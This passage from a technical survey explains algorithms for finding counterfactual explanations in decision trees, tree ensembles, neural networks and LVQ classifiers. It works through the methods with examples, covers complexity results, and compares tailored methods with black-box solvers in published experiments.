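Suppose the original input is (3, 5) and the box is [4, 7] × [2, 6]. The first feature is below 4, so it moves to 4. The second is already between 2 and 6, so it stays at 5. The closest point in the box is therefore (4, 5), which is at a distance of 1 and changes one feature. If the tree requires the first feature to be strictly greater than 4, that feature must move slightly past 4.

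Within one box, the clamped point is best for both proximity (L1 or L2 distance) and sparsity (the L0 count), because every point in the box must change the out-of-range features by at least as much, and clamping changes nothing else. These measures can conflict only in the choice of box. For example, if the tree also has a suitable leaf with the box [3.3, 4] × [5.4, 6], clamping gives (3.3, 5.4), which has an L1 distance of 0.7 and changes two features. This point is better under L1 distance, while (4, 5) is better under the L0 count.

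The amount of computation grows with the number of leaves times the number of features, which is small for a single tree. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada also handle oblique trees, whose splits use weighted sums of features. Each leaf is then a region with slanted sides, and the algorithm solves a linear or quadratic program for each, as in the LVQ loop.

### Exact search in tree ensembles

In an ensemble, each input reaches one leaf in every tree, and the output depends on all of these leaves together. Suppose three trees vote by majority on the original input (3, 5). The first accepts when a > 4, the second when a > 6 and the third when b > 6. Leaving out the tiny steps past each threshold, the possibilities are:

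| Range of a | Range of b | Votes to accept | L1 distance | Features changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 4 | up to 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| up to 4 | above 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 to 6 | up to 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 to 6 | above 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| above 6 | up to 6 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| above 6 | above 6 | 3 | 4 | 2 |

The closest counterfactual under L1 distance is just past (4, 6), and the one with the fewest changes is just past (6, 5). Clamping finds the distance to each box, so the only difficulty is the number of boxes. A hundred trees with 32 leaves each have 32¹⁰⁰ combinations of leaves. Most are contradictory, but *Very fast, approximate counterfactual explanations for decision forests* (Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada, 2023) reports more than a million non-empty regions with only a handful of ordinary trees on small datasets. Exact methods rule out large groups of regions at once instead of checking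 each one.

*Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles* (Parmentier and Vidal, 2021) introduces OCEAN, which encodes the trees in a mixed-integer program, where the constraints are linear and some variables must be whole numbers. One unit of flow passes from the root of each tree to a leaf, and one yes-or-no variable per level decides whether it turns left or right. A hundred trees of depth 5 need 500 of these variables, whereas using one per leaf would require up to 3,200.

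The trees must also agree on the feature values. OCEAN cuts each numerical feature's range at every threshold in the ensemble. If a runs from 0 to 10 in the example, the segments are 0–4, 4–6 and 6–10, and the formulation writes

a = 4μ₀ + 2μ₁ + 4μ₂

where each μ lies between 0 and 1 and gives the share of its segment that the value fills. If a tree's flow takes the branch a > 4, the constraints set μ₀ to 1 and make μ₁ slightly positive. If it takes the other branch, they set μ₁ to 0. All trees share these variables, so no two trees can take branches that contradict each other. A last set of constraints adds up the scores of the chosen leaves and requires the target class to win.

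The solver first lets the yes-or-no variables take fractional values, which gives an easy linear program under L1 distance. Its optimum is a lower bound on the counterfactual's distance, because the original problem allows fewer solutions. The solver then sets one of the variables to 0 in one branch and to 1 in another, and computes a new bound for each. It discards any branch whose bound is no lower than the distance of the best counterfactual found so far. When no branches are left, that counterfactual is optimal. L0 distance needs extra yes-or-no variables, and L2 distance makes the objective quadratic.

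CPCF, Khouna and colleagues' constraint programming method, runs on CP-SAT and stores only which interval each numerical feature falls in. This loses nothing, because the ensemble gives the same output throughout an interval, and clamping the original value to the interval gives the closest point in it. In the example, the three intervals of a are at distances 0, 1 and 3, and the two intervals of b are at distances 0 and 1. Switching to another distance measure mostly means replacing these numbers. Because the formulation requires whole numbers, Khouna and colleagues multiply the leaf scores by a billion and round them.

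Constraint programming narrows the options by deduction. Suppose the solver has found the counterfactual just past (6, 5), at a cost of 3, and now requires a lower cost. The interval a > 6 alone costs 3, so the solver removes it. The second tree then can't accept, so the first and third both must. This forces a above 4 and b above 6, at a cost of 2. Those two votes already cost 2, so requiring a cost below 2 leads to a contradiction, which proves that the new counterfactual is optimal.

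A third approach uses maximum satisfiability, or MaxSAT, in which every variable is true or false. Raevskaya and Lehtonen introduced this approach in 2025 for forests where each tree casts one vote. As Khouna and colleagues describe it, the formulation has a variable for each statement such as "a is at most 4". The hard clauses, which every solution must satisfy, require that if a is at most 4 it is also at most 6, that each tree has exactly one active leaf, that an active leaf implies all the conditions on its path, and that enough trees vote for the target class.

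Soft clauses may be broken for a penalty, and the penalties add up to the distance. For the original input (3, 5), breaking "a is at most 4" adds a penalty of 1, the distance from 3 to 4. Breaking "a is at most 6" adds 2 more, the distance from 4 to 6. Moving a past 6 breaks both clauses, for a total penalty of 3, which equals the L1 distance. The approach suits ensembles that use simple votes, because the target condition then only requires counting true statements. In many ensembles, each leaf contributes a numerical score instead. Khouna and colleagues extended the encoding to these, but comparing weighted sums takes far more clauses.

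### Regions computed in advance

OCEAN, CPCF and MaxSAT start a new search for every input. *Counterfactual Maps* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2026) instead does most of its computation once per model. It uses an earlier method for replacing an ensemble with a single equivalent tree to convert the ensemble into non-overlapping boxes, which together give the same output as the ensemble for every input. Adjacent boxes with the same label can merge, so there may be far fewer boxes than combinations of intervals. In the three-tree example, two boxes cover all valid inputs. One has a above 6 and any b, and the other has a between 4 and 6 and b above 6.

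For each class, the method arranges the boxes in a search tree. Every node stores a box that encloses all the boxes below it. To answer a query, the method computes the distance from the original input to these enclosing boxes and searches the closest first. No box inside can be closer than the enclosing one, so the search can stop once the next enclosing box is at least as far away as the closest box found so far. Clamping the input to that closest box gives the counterfactual. The proof covers L1, L2 and the related norms, with or without feature weights.

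The number of boxes can grow exponentially in the worst case, so the preparation can take a lot of computation. A faster variant stops after a fixed number of boxes and leaves part of the input space unresolved. Let U be the distance to the nearest known box with the requested label, and L the distance to the nearest unresolved region. If U is at most L, nothing in the unresolved part can be closer, so the answer is still optimal. If U is 3 and L is 2.5, the closest counterfactual is between 2.5 and 3 away, so the user has a valid answer that is at most 0.5 farther away than the closest one.

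### Shortcuts that give up the proof

*Interpretable Predictions of Tree-based Ensembles via Actionable Feature Tweaking* (Tolomei, Haines and colleagues, 2017) presents a method called feature tweaking. For each tree that votes against the requested class, the method builds one candidate for every leaf that would vote for that class, with feature values just past the thresholds on the leaf's path. It then runs each candidate through the whole ensemble and, among those assigned to the requested class, keeps the one that changes the input least.

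In the three-tree example, the candidates are just past (4, 5), (6, 5) and (3, 6). The first and third win only one vote each. The second wins two, because a value above 6 is also above 4, so feature tweaking returns it at a distance of 3. The closest counterfactual is at a distance of 2, but it combines small changes that flip two different trees, and no candidate includes both. If the second tree tested a third feature instead, each candidate would win only one vote and feature tweaking would return nothing, even though changing two features would work.

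Another problem is that the original formula sets every feature on the path to a point near its threshold, even features that already satisfy their condition. For a leaf with the conditions a > 4 and b ≤ 6, it would move (3, 5) to just above 4 and just below 6, which changes b unnecessarily and nearly doubles the distance. This may be why Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada found that the method is not always optimal even for a single tree, although Tolomei and colleagues had stated that the single-tree problem can be solved optimally. *Learning Decision Trees and Forests with Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) describes a version that fixes this problem by computing the smallest move into each leaf's box, but it still relies on one tree at a time.

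Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada's LIRE (live region search) considers whole ensemble regions, but only those that contain data. It passes every available data point through the forest and records the leaf the point reaches in each tree. These leaves overlap in a box. There are at most as many boxes as data points, so the algorithm can clamp the original input to every box with the requested label and keep the closest result. This result is always valid if the forest gives at least one data point the requested label.

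How far LIRE is from the optimum depends on where the data lie. Suppose the only accepted data points in the example are (7, 5) and (8, 7). Neither is in the box with a between 4 and 6 and b above 6, so LIRE skips that box and returns a point just past (6, 5), at a distance of 3. Returning the nearest accepted data point would give (7, 5), at a distance of 4. LIRE never does worse than that, because each accepted data point lies inside a box that LIRE searches. Adding trees makes the approximation worse, since the number of regions keeps growing while the number containing data can't exceed the size of the dataset.

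Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada argue that skipping empty regions also makes the results more realistic. On this view, LIRE exactly solves a different problem, that of finding the closest counterfactual in a region where real cases occur. That is a reasonable aim for advice to an applicant, and it means that a longer distance is partly the result of requiring plausibility. The extra distance in feature tweaking brings no such benefit. According to Khouna and colleagues, EECE, which Zhang and Zhong published in 2025, combines the two approaches by adding LIRE's regions to an improved set of single-tree candidates, so that it always has a valid answer to fall back on.

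### Neural networks

Ordinary gradient steps on a neural network change almost every feature a little. Sadiku, Wagner and colleagues (2024), in *S-CFE*, use proximal gradient steps to avoid this. They divide the objective into a smooth part h, which contains the squared distance, the classification loss and a plausibility term, and a part g, which contains the limits on each feature and a penalty for changing features. Each iteration has two steps:

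z = x′ − σ∇h(x′)

new x′ = the u that minimises ‖u − z‖²/(2σ) + g(u)

The first step is an ordinary gradient step of size σ, which gives a point z. The second looks for a point near z that has a low penalty. If the penalty is β for each changed feature and we ignore the feature limits, the second step keeps each change whose square is greater than 2σβ and restores the other features to their original values.

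With σ = 0.1 and β = 0.2, the cutoff is 0.2. If the gradient step has changed a by 1.9 and b by 0.1, the second step keeps the change in a and resets b to its original value. An L1 penalty with the same β would shrink both changes by 0.02, leaving b changed by 0.08. If resetting b makes the input invalid, the next gradient step can move a further to compensate. The method can therefore reset features and compensate for the resets during the search, which most black-box solvers can do only afterwards. Sadiku and colleagues also describe a version that allows at most m features to change.

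The cutoff can also keep the search stuck at the original input. If the search starts there and the first gradient step changes no feature by more than 0.2, the second step undoes every change. Validity is again only a term in the objective, so its weight needs tuning. Under mild conditions, the version with a fixed limit on changes converges to a point where small steps no longer help, but that point may be far from the closest counterfactual.

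Integer programming can provide a proof for networks built from ReLU units. A ReLU unit receives a weighted sum s and outputs y, which equals s if s is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose the feature ranges guarantee that s lies between a negative number L and a positive number U. A yes-or-no variable v and four linear constraints then reproduce the unit exactly:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ s, y ≤ U·v, y ≤ s − L·(1 − v)

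The second and fourth constraints force y to equal s when v = 1, and the first and third force y to be 0 when v = 0. Once every v has a value, the network is linear, and a linear program finds the closest counterfactual under L1 distance. A network with n such units has up to 2ⁿ combinations, so the solver again relies on bounds to discard most of them.

How tight these bounds are depends on L and U. A unit with s = 0 has a true output of 0, but with L = −3 and U = 5, a fractional v of 3/8 lets y rise to 1.875. With L = −1 and U = 1, y can reach at most 0.5. Loose limits let the relaxed network produce outputs that the real one can't, and these errors build up from layer to layer. Sadiku and colleagues describe a 2024 method by Tsiourvas and colleagues that reduces the work by searching only the linear pieces of the network that contain points of the requested class, a restriction similar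 to LIRE's.

### Frozen features and other constraints

The search may have to keep some features, such as age, at their original values so that the counterfactual is actionable. In most of these methods, fixing these features makes the problem smaller.

| Method | How to freeze feature j |
|---|---|
| LVQ programs | add the equation x′ⱼ = xⱼ |
| Single tree | skip leaves whose range for j excludes xⱼ |
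| OCEAN | fix the segment variables of j at their original values |
| CPCF | allow only the original value of j |
| MaxSAT | turn the soft clauses for j into hard ones |
| Counterfactual maps | remove unsuitable boxes in advance, or make changes to j prohibitively expensive |
| Feature tweaking | reject candidates that change j |
| LIRE | shrink every box to xⱼ and drop the empty ones |
| Proximal gradient | set both limits for j to xⱼ |
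| ReLU integer program | add the equation x′ⱼ = xⱼ |

Constraints that link several features are harder for methods that rely on clamping, because clamping treats each feature separately, but linear and integer programs can include these constraints directly. Artelt and Hammer asked what would bring a house's predicted price below $160,000 if five deck, porch and pool features were held fixed. In the first answer, the first floor shrank from 1,120 to 366 square feet and the second floor grew from 468 to 1,824. They then added the constraint that the second floor can't be larger than the first, and the program returned 1,454 square feet for each floor.

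The new answer still described an impossible house, with a living area of 3,125 square feet but two floors that add up to only 2,908. In the original data, the living area was exactly the sum of the floors. One more linear equation would enforce this, but the user has to think to add it.

OCEAN and CPCF can also include a general plausibility check using an isolation forest, a set of random trees in which unusual inputs tend to reach a leaf after only a few splits. The formulation gives these trees their own leaf variables and requires a minimum average depth, which excludes inputs unlike the training data.

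Constraints can also leave no counterfactual. In the three-tree example, if *a* must stay at 3, only the third tree can accept, so no value of *b* produces a majority. OCEAN, CPCF and MaxSAT can prove that no counterfactual exists. When feature tweaking or LIRE finds nothing, a counterfactual may still exist among the combinations or regions it skipped. One may also exist when a black-box solver uses up its queries without finding any.

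## What theory says about the gap

Checking every region of valid inputs would always find the closest counterfactual, but there may be too many to check. Complexity theory separates the models that allow a faster method from those that probably don't, which gives a first idea of how much an algorithm can gain from knowing the model.

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as n³ for a problem of size n. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem whose answers can be checked in polynomial time, including many scheduling and logic problems for which decades of research have found none. An NP-hard problem can be solved in polynomial time only if P = NP, which most researchers doubt.

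### Models with an efficient exact method

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, proved that for a linear classifier with yes-or-no features, the smallest number of feature changes needed to change the decision is easy to find. Their method ranks the features by how far flipping each one moves the score in the right direction, then flips them in that order until the decision changes.

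Suppose a model accepts when 4a + 3b − 2c + d ≥ 6, and the original input has only c switched on. Its score is −2, so it needs 8 more points. Flipping a, b, c and d would add 4, 3, 2 and 1. The best two flips add only 7 and the best three add 9, so the closest counterfactual changes three features.

The programs for linear classifiers with numerical features and for LVQ models with a shared metric also take polynomial time, as does clamping for a single tree.

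The LVQ result depends on how the classifier measures distance. *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues, 2025) studies classifiers that take a majority vote among the k nearest stored points. With k = 1, such a classifier is LVQ with every stored point as a prototype. If the classifier and the user both measure by L2 distance, the boundary between two stored points is flat, and finding the closest counterfactual takes polynomial time for any fixed k. If both use L1 distance, the boundary bends and the problem is NP-hard even with one stored point per class.

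The proof turns the search into a knapsack problem. The original input is zero in every feature. The accepting point has the value wᵢ in feature i, and the refusing point is only slightly lower. Raising feature i does not affect the comparison between the two points until the feature almost reaches wᵢ, when the comparison shifts by a fixed amount vᵢ. Each feature is therefore either left at zero or raised to about wᵢ, with a weight of wᵢ and a gain of vᵢ. The label changes when the gains reach half of their possible total, so the closest counterfactual raises the set of features that reaches this threshold with the smallest total weight.

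An LVQ model that classifies by L2 distance avoids this problem, even if the user measures the change by L1. Yes-or-no features reintroduce it, because a linear program may return a value such as 0.4 where only 0 or 1 is valid. Barceló and colleagues prove that this case is NP-hard for nearest-neighbour classifiers, and the result also applies to LVQ models with many prototypes. The efficient LVQ method therefore needs numerical features as well as a shared metric.

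### Models where exact search is hard

The 2020 paper proved that finding the fewest changes to yes-or-no features that alter the prediction is NP-hard for ReLU networks, even those with only a few layers. The problem is also NP-hard for tree ensembles, although it is easy for a single tree. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) separates the effect of the number of models in an ensemble from the effect of their size. Explaining an ensemble remains hard even when each model has a constant size, but it becomes tractable when the ensemble consists of a small number of decision trees.

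The number of trees matters so much because the number of leaf combinations grows exponentially with it. Three trees with 32 leaves each have 32,768 combinations, and a computer can clamp the original input to each one in moments, but ten such trees have about 10¹⁵.

The same paper finds that even an ensemble of a constant number of linear models is hard to explain. Suppose three linear models vote on yes-or-no features. One always rejects, one accepts if a weighted sum is at least 50, and one accepts if the same sum is at most 50. A majority accepts only when the sum is exactly 50, and choosing features whose weights add up to an exact total is a classic NP-hard problem. With numerical features this example would be easy, because a linear program could set the sum to 50.

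Models that people can read easily may still be hard to search for counterfactuals. In *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025) prove a hardness result (W[2]-hardness) for decision lists, which apply if-then rules in order, and decision sets, which use unordered rules. The result makes it unlikely that the search is always quick when only a few features need to change. The running time probably has to grow by more than a constant factor for each extra change, as it does in exhaustive search.

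For LVQ models with separate metrics, the evidence is weaker. Artelt and Hammer approximate because non-convex quadratic problems are NP-hard in general, but this does not prove that every problem from an LVQ model is hard. With L2 distance and only one refusing prototype, each program has a single quadratic constraint, and standard optimisation methods can solve it exactly. The difficulty comes from having several such constraints.

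### Whether a near-optimal answer is easier

Artelt and colleagues prove that, assuming P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a value within a factor of 2^p(n) of the minimum for the weighted objective of loss plus cost. Here n is the size of the model and p is any polynomial. Such a guarantee would be much looser than always coming within, say, 10% of the shortest distance, which would be good enough for most purposes. The theorems assume yes-or-no features, a squared-error loss and a cost that is at most polynomial in n. They cover ReLU networks with one hidden layer, sums or averages of trees, and nearest-neighbour models that average the values of many neighbours.

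The proof starts from a logical formula and builds a model that outputs 0 if the input satisfies the formula and a very large number if it does not. The requested output is 0. Suppose the penalty for changing the input is never more than 20, and an algorithm is guaranteed to come within a factor of 1,000 of the minimum objective. If the formula has a solution, the minimum is at most 20, so the algorithm must return an input with an objective of at most 20,000. If the model outputs at least 142 for every input that fails the formula, the squared loss for those inputs is at least 20,164, so the algorithm must return an input that satisfies the formula. The algorithm could therefore be used to decide whether a formula has a solution, which is NP-hard.

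The hard part in this proof is finding any valid input. Once the algorithm has one, the objective is at most 20. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out an algorithm that starts from a known valid point, such as a training example or an LVQ prototype with the requested label, and gets close to the shortest distance.

Weng and colleagues showed in 2018 that, assuming P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm for ReLU networks with n neurons can guarantee an L1 distance within a factor much smaller than ln n of the optimum. Artelt and colleagues also discuss this result. For 1,000 neurons, ln n is about 7, but the result describes growth in large networks and doesn't give a precise limit for any one of them.

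These limits apply to both tailored methods and black-box solvers. Anyone with full access to the model can run a black-box solver and answer its queries, so a fast black-box solver with a guarantee would also be a fast full-access algorithm with that guarantee. Hardness therefore limits what an algorithm can guarantee by using knowledge of the model, but it does not make black-box solvers more capable.

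### Searching with queries alone

A user who can only query the model could try every small change. With 30 features and ten alternative values for each, there would be C(30, k) · 10ᵏ ways to change exactly k features.

| Features changed | Sets of features | Queries | Time at 10,000 queries a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 300 | 0.03 seconds |
| 2 | 435 | 43,500 | 4 seconds |
| 3 | 4,060 | 4.1 million | 7 minutes |
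| 4 | 27,405 | 274 million | 8 hours |
| 5 | 142,506 | 14.3 billion | 16 days |

Trying all changes to one or two features takes fewer queries than the 100,000 that a genetic algorithm typically uses, and it proves whether a counterfactual with so few changes exists. For numerical features, the proof covers only the ten values tried. Exhaustive search is impractical for most users at four changes, and three may be too expensive if the interface charges for each query.

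Access to the model's structure can save nearly all of these queries. A decision tree with 30 tests in a row can accept exactly one input, which differs from the original in two features. An algorithm that can read the tree finds this input at the tree's only accepting leaf. A solver that receives only labels would need about 21,750 queries on average, even if its search were restricted to inputs that differ in exactly two features.

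But suppose the tree tests only those two features and ignores the other 28. If the solver gives every feature a random alternative value, it has a one-in-100 chance of getting both right. It therefore needs about 100 queries on average to find a valid input, and can then use 30 more to reset every feature that doesn't matter. The gap between full access and queries depends on both the type of model and how much of the input space is valid.

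*A query-optimal algorithm for finding counterfactuals* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gives much better bounds for monotone models, where raising a feature can never turn acceptance into refusal. The bounds depend on the model's sensitivity S. The sensitivity at one input is the number of features that could each flip the label on their own, and S is the largest such number over all inputs. For example, S is 2 for a model with 100 yes-or-no features that accepts if at least two of the first three are "yes", because at most two features can flip the label on their own at any one input.

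Let d be the number of features and Δ the smallest number of changes that gives a counterfactual. The bounds on queries are:

exhaustive search: d^O(Δ)

their algorithm: S^O(Δ) · log d

any algorithm: at least S^Ω(Δ) + Ω(log d)

The symbols O and Ω hide constants, here inside the exponents, so the formulas describe how the number of queries grows, not the actual number. In the example, exhaustive search from an input of all "no" may need 5,050 queries, 100 for single changes and 4,950 for pairs. The algorithm's bound replaces the 100 features with the sensitivity of 2 and depends on the number of features only through its logarithm.

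The algorithm behaves as if it had a decision tree that matches the model exactly, but it builds only the branches it needs. It uses queries to find a small set of features that can determine the output regardless of the others, and tests these features at the top of the tree. It then follows the original input's path, then the paths that depart from it in one feature, then two, and so on until one leads to the other label. The tree's depth depends on S and not on d, which keeps the search small. With high probability, the algorithm finds every set of features that gives a counterfactual with the fewest changes.

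The lower bound means that finding the sparsest counterfactual can still take many queries. In the proof, a model accepts one secret set of Δ changes and any set of more than Δ changes. With 30 sensitive features and a secret set of four, an algorithm needs about 13,700 queries for an even chance of finding the set. But changing any five of the 30 features also works, so finding a counterfactual with five changes takes only one query. A user who can accept one extra change may therefore need very few queries.

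Blanc and colleagues also show a weakness of methods that change one feature at a time. Suppose one of 1,000 yes-or-no features decides the output. Testing the features separately takes 500 queries for a 50% chance of finding the deciding one. Flipping half of them together shows which half contains it, so ten halvings are enough to find it. Genetic crossover also changes several features at once, so this limit doesn't apply to it.

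All of these results are for monotone models, with distance measured only by the number of changed features. A lender may require its model to be monotone in income, but ordinary neural networks and tree ensembles usually aren't monotone. The paper leaves other distances to future work.

### Where the gap should shrink

If a tailored method finds the closest counterfactual, a black-box solver can at best tie with it, and does worse whenever its search falls short. But a tailored method that has to approximate can also fail. For example, the convex approximation for LVQ that settled on a counterfactual three times as far away as necessary would lose to a sampler that happened to try a few points on the other side. Tailored methods should therefore have the largest advantage where the model's structure makes the problem easy to solve.

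| Model and tailored method | Guarantee | Expected advantage in distance |
|---|---|---|
| Single tree, clamping | closest, quickly | large |
| LVQ with a shared metric, numerical features | closest, quickly | large |
| Tree ensemble, exact solver | closest, if the solver finishes | large when it finishes |
| Tree ensemble, heuristic | none on distance | smaller |
| LVQ with separate metrics, convex approximation | none on distance | smaller |
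| ReLU network, gradient method | none on distance | smaller |

The table omits linear models because they can be easy for both black-box solvers and model-specific algorithms. If the model returns its score, d + 1 queries are enough to recover all of its weights. For example, scores of 0, 2 and 1 at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) determine the linear model 2a + b. A user who suspects that the model is linear can then solve the problem as if they had full access. A large gap requires structure that the model-specific algorithm can use and that is hard to learn from queries.

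NP-hardness is also a poor guide to typical cases, because a problem can be NP-hard even if only some of its instances are very difficult. In one example from Barceló and colleagues, the closest counterfactual turns a handwritten 4 into a 9 by changing 13 of 784 black-or-white pixels. There are about 6 × 10²⁷ ways to choose 13 pixels, but their solvers handled hard problems with hundreds of features and thousands of stored points in under two minutes on a 2020 laptop. Exact solvers for tree ensembles often finish in seconds, although in 2023 Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada described the running times of mixed-integer methods as "wildly variable". When such a solver finishes, the tailored method keeps its full advantage, even on a model classed as hard in theory.

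Theory also bounds the computation needed to guarantee the closest counterfactual, not the distance a heuristic reaches. A genetic search may find the closest counterfactual nearly every time without being able to prove that it is the closest, and a tailored heuristic may do worse. Artelt and colleagues call for more work on average cases and note that problems with continuous features remain largely unexplored. For now, only measured distances can test the prediction. LVQ suits such a test because one model with a shared metric and another with separate metrics can be trained on the same data, and the tailored method has to approximate only for the second.

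## Controlled comparisons on prototype classifiers

In 2019, Artelt and Hammer compared their tailored programs with Nelder–Mead and CMA-ES on three datasets. On each dataset, they trained a plain LVQ model, a model with one learned matrix shared by all prototypes, and a model with separate matrices. The tailored programs are exact for the plain and shared-matrix models but only approximate for the model with separate matrices.

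Every model had three prototypes per class. The datasets cover breast tumours (benign or malignant), handwritten digits, and houses in Ames, Iowa. For the houses, the model predicts whether the price is at least $160,000. Artelt and Hammer reduced the tumour data to 5 features and the digits to 10 with principal component analysis, which replaces the original features with a few weighted sums of them. They held five of the nine house features fixed, so only four could change. General optimisers should work well with so few features.

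The table gives mean L1 distances from four-fold cross-validation, which repeats the experiment with a different quarter of the data held out each time. Each ratio is a solver's mean divided by the tailored method's mean.

| Data | Metric | Nelder–Mead | CMA-ES | Tailored | Ratios (Nelder–Mead, CMA-ES) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours | plain | 3.26 | 3.28 | 1.96 | 1.66, 1.67 |
| Tumours | shared matrix | 2.71 | 6.49 | 2.46 | 1.10, 2.64 |
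| Tumours | separate matrices | 2.00 | 1.61 | 1.57 | 1.27, 1.03 |
| Digits | plain | 6.51 | 6.53 | 3.99 | 1.63, 1.64 |
| Digits | shared matrix | 21.34 | 11.63 | 4.40 | 4.85, 2.64 |
| Digits | separate matrices | 8.12 | 7.88 | 7.53 | 1.08, 1.05 |
| Houses | plain | 3.81 | 3.85 | 3.32 | 1.15, 1.16 |
| Houses | shared matrix | 5.06 | 8.63 | 3.78 | 1.34, 2.28 |
| Houses | separate matrices | 12.74 | 12.59 | 8.20 | 1.55, 1.54 |

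The tailored programs had the shorter mean distance in all 18 comparisons. With the plain and shared metrics, the ratios compare each solver with the proven optimum, but with separate matrices they compare one heuristic with another. CMA-ES's ratio of 1.03 on the tumour data therefore doesn't mean it came within 3% of the closest counterfactual.

In theory, the gap should shrink with separate matrices. It did on the tumour and digit data, where the better of the two solvers was 3% and 5% behind, respectively, but it grew to 54% on the house data.

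It is also hard to judge sparsity from these distances. On the tumour and digit data, L1 distance favours changing few principal components, but each component is a weighted sum of the original features, so changing one generally changes many of those features a little. Artelt and Hammer did not report how many features changed.

### A penalty that pulls too far

With the plain metric, Nelder–Mead and CMA-ES finished within about 1% of each other on every dataset. Because the two methods search very differently, this agreement suggests that both usually reached the minimum of the objective. If so, a better solver would not have helped, because the minimum was 15% to 67% farther away than the closest counterfactual.

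The objective came from ceml, Artelt's Python toolbox for counterfactuals. Its loss is the distance to the nearest prototype with the requested label, which keeps falling after the input has crossed the boundary. In the running example, the accepting prototype is at (3.2, 1.6), the refusing one is at (0, 0), and the closest counterfactual to (0, 0) is (2, 0). With squared distance as the loss and a weight of 1 on the L1 distance, the objective is

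minimise (a − 3.2)² + (b − 1.6)² + |a| + |b|

The minimum is at (2.7, 1.1), where the L1 distance is 3.8, nearly twice the shortest possible. The objective is 4.3 there and 6 at (2, 0), so a perfect solver would return the more distant point. A weight of 1 is the default in ceml's documentation, but the 2019 paper does not state the weight it used. In the example, raising the weight to about 2.67 reduces the distance to 2.13, but any higher weight makes the minimum invalid.

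A different loss would avoid the problem. It could charge only for the amount by which the input is closer to the refusing prototype than to the accepting one:

max(0, ‖x′ − p‖² − ‖x′ − q‖²) = max(0, 12.8 − 6.4a − 3.2b)

This loss is zero for every valid input, and adding the L1 distance to it puts the minimum at exactly (2, 0). It needs no more information than ceml's loss, which also uses the prototypes. This loss could therefore probably close much of the gap on plain LVQ without a tailored algorithm. The solvers had access to the prototypes, so the results don't show how well a user with only a prediction interface would do.

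With a shared learned matrix, the two solvers no longer give similar results. Nelder–Mead's mean is almost twice that of CMA-ES on the digits but less than half of it on the tumours. Both minimised the same objective, so at least one of them must often have stopped short of the minimum. This may be because a learned matrix can weight some directions far more heavily than others, giving the objective long, narrow valleys. The paper reports no query limits or restarts, and a few very large values could account for much of a mean like 21.34. Neither solver was better on every dataset, so a user could run both on each input and keep the closer valid counterfactual.

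### Missing answers and running times

The means for separate matrices may also not be comparable, because Nelder–Mead and CMA-ES found no counterfactual in 5% to 60% of cases, and Artelt and Hammer don't say whether the tailored method's mean covers the same inputs as the solvers' means.

This could easily change the ranking. Suppose the tailored method needs a distance of 1 for six inputs and 5 for four harder ones, for a mean of 2.6. A solver that moves 50% farther on the six easy inputs and fails on the other four has a mean of 1.5 over its successes. Its mean is 42% lower, although it did worse on every input. The means of 1.61 and 1.57 on the tumour data are therefore weak evidence that CMA-ES nearly matched the tailored method.

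The solvers could also have returned the nearest prototype with the requested label whenever the search failed. This would have been easy, since the loss already used the prototypes' positions. Because such a prototype is itself a valid counterfactual, the fallback would have raised validity to 100%, but it would also have increased the mean distance.

The tailored programs ran between 1.5 and 158 times faster. Artelt and Hammer give no absolute times and don't break the range down by model, so the practical difference is hard to judge. If a tailored program took 10 milliseconds, a solver 158 times slower would take 1.6 seconds, which a single applicant would hardly notice. A bank explaining a million decisions one after another would need 18 days instead of three hours.

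### Explaining why a model declines to answer

Artelt, Brinkrolf and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Reject Options of Learning Vector Quantization Classifiers*, counted how many features each counterfactual changed. They studied classifiers with a reject option, which give no answer when their certainty is below a threshold θ. A counterfactual here is a small change to the input that makes the classifier give an answer, whatever the class. A doctor could use it to see which unusual blood values led a diagnostic model to reject a case.

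They tested three measures of certainty on LVQ models with a shared matrix. Let p₊ be the nearest prototype and p₋ the nearest prototype with a different label, and let d₊ and d₋ be the squared distances to them. Two of the measures are simple formulas:

relative similarity = (d₋ − d₊) / (d₋ + d₊)

boundary distance = (d₋ − d₊) / (2‖p₊ − p₋‖²)

In the running example, the point (2.4, 0.8) has squared distances of 1.28 and 6.4, so its relative similarity is 0.67 and its boundary distance is 0.2. With ordinary Euclidean distance, 0.2 means the point lies a fifth of the prototypes' separation from the boundary. Both measures are zero on the boundary. Relative similarity also approaches zero far from all prototypes, so a value near zero can also indicate an input unlike anything in the training data.

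The third measure is the probability of the most likely class. Artelt and colleagues obtain it by training an LVQ model for each pair of classes, converting each model's relative similarity into a probability with an S-shaped curve, and combining the pairwise probabilities.

The tailored method again loops over the prototypes, solving linear programs for boundary distance and convex quadratic programs for relative similarity. The comparison methods were Nelder–Mead with a penalty for too little certainty, and a lookup of the nearest training example that the classifier does not reject. The datasets describe wines, breast tumours, patients tested for liver fibrosis, and pregnancies screened for chromosomal abnormalities such as trisomy 21. The table gives the mean number of features changed for the two simpler measures.

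| Measure | Data (features) | Nelder–Mead | Tailored | Training example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative similarity | wine (13) | 11.14 | 5.68 | 13.0 |
| Relative similarity | tumours (30) | 27.64 | 12.69 | 30.0 |
| Relative similarity | fibrosis (12) | 10.52 | 4.07 | 12.0 |
| Relative similarity | pregnancies (18) | 16.14 | 4.39 | 11.0 |
| Boundary distance | wine (13) | 10.98 | 2.80 | 13.0 |
| Boundary distance | tumours (30) | 27.50 | 4.16 | 30.0 |
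| Boundary distance | fibrosis (12) | 10.31 | 1.88 | 12.0 |
| Boundary distance | pregnancies (18) | 16.02 | 2.12 | 11.0 |

Nelder–Mead's counterfactuals were valid in at least 99% of cases, but they changed between two and nearly eight times as many features. On the pregnancy data, even the nearest accepted training example, which requires no optimisation, changed fewer features than Nelder–Mead did.

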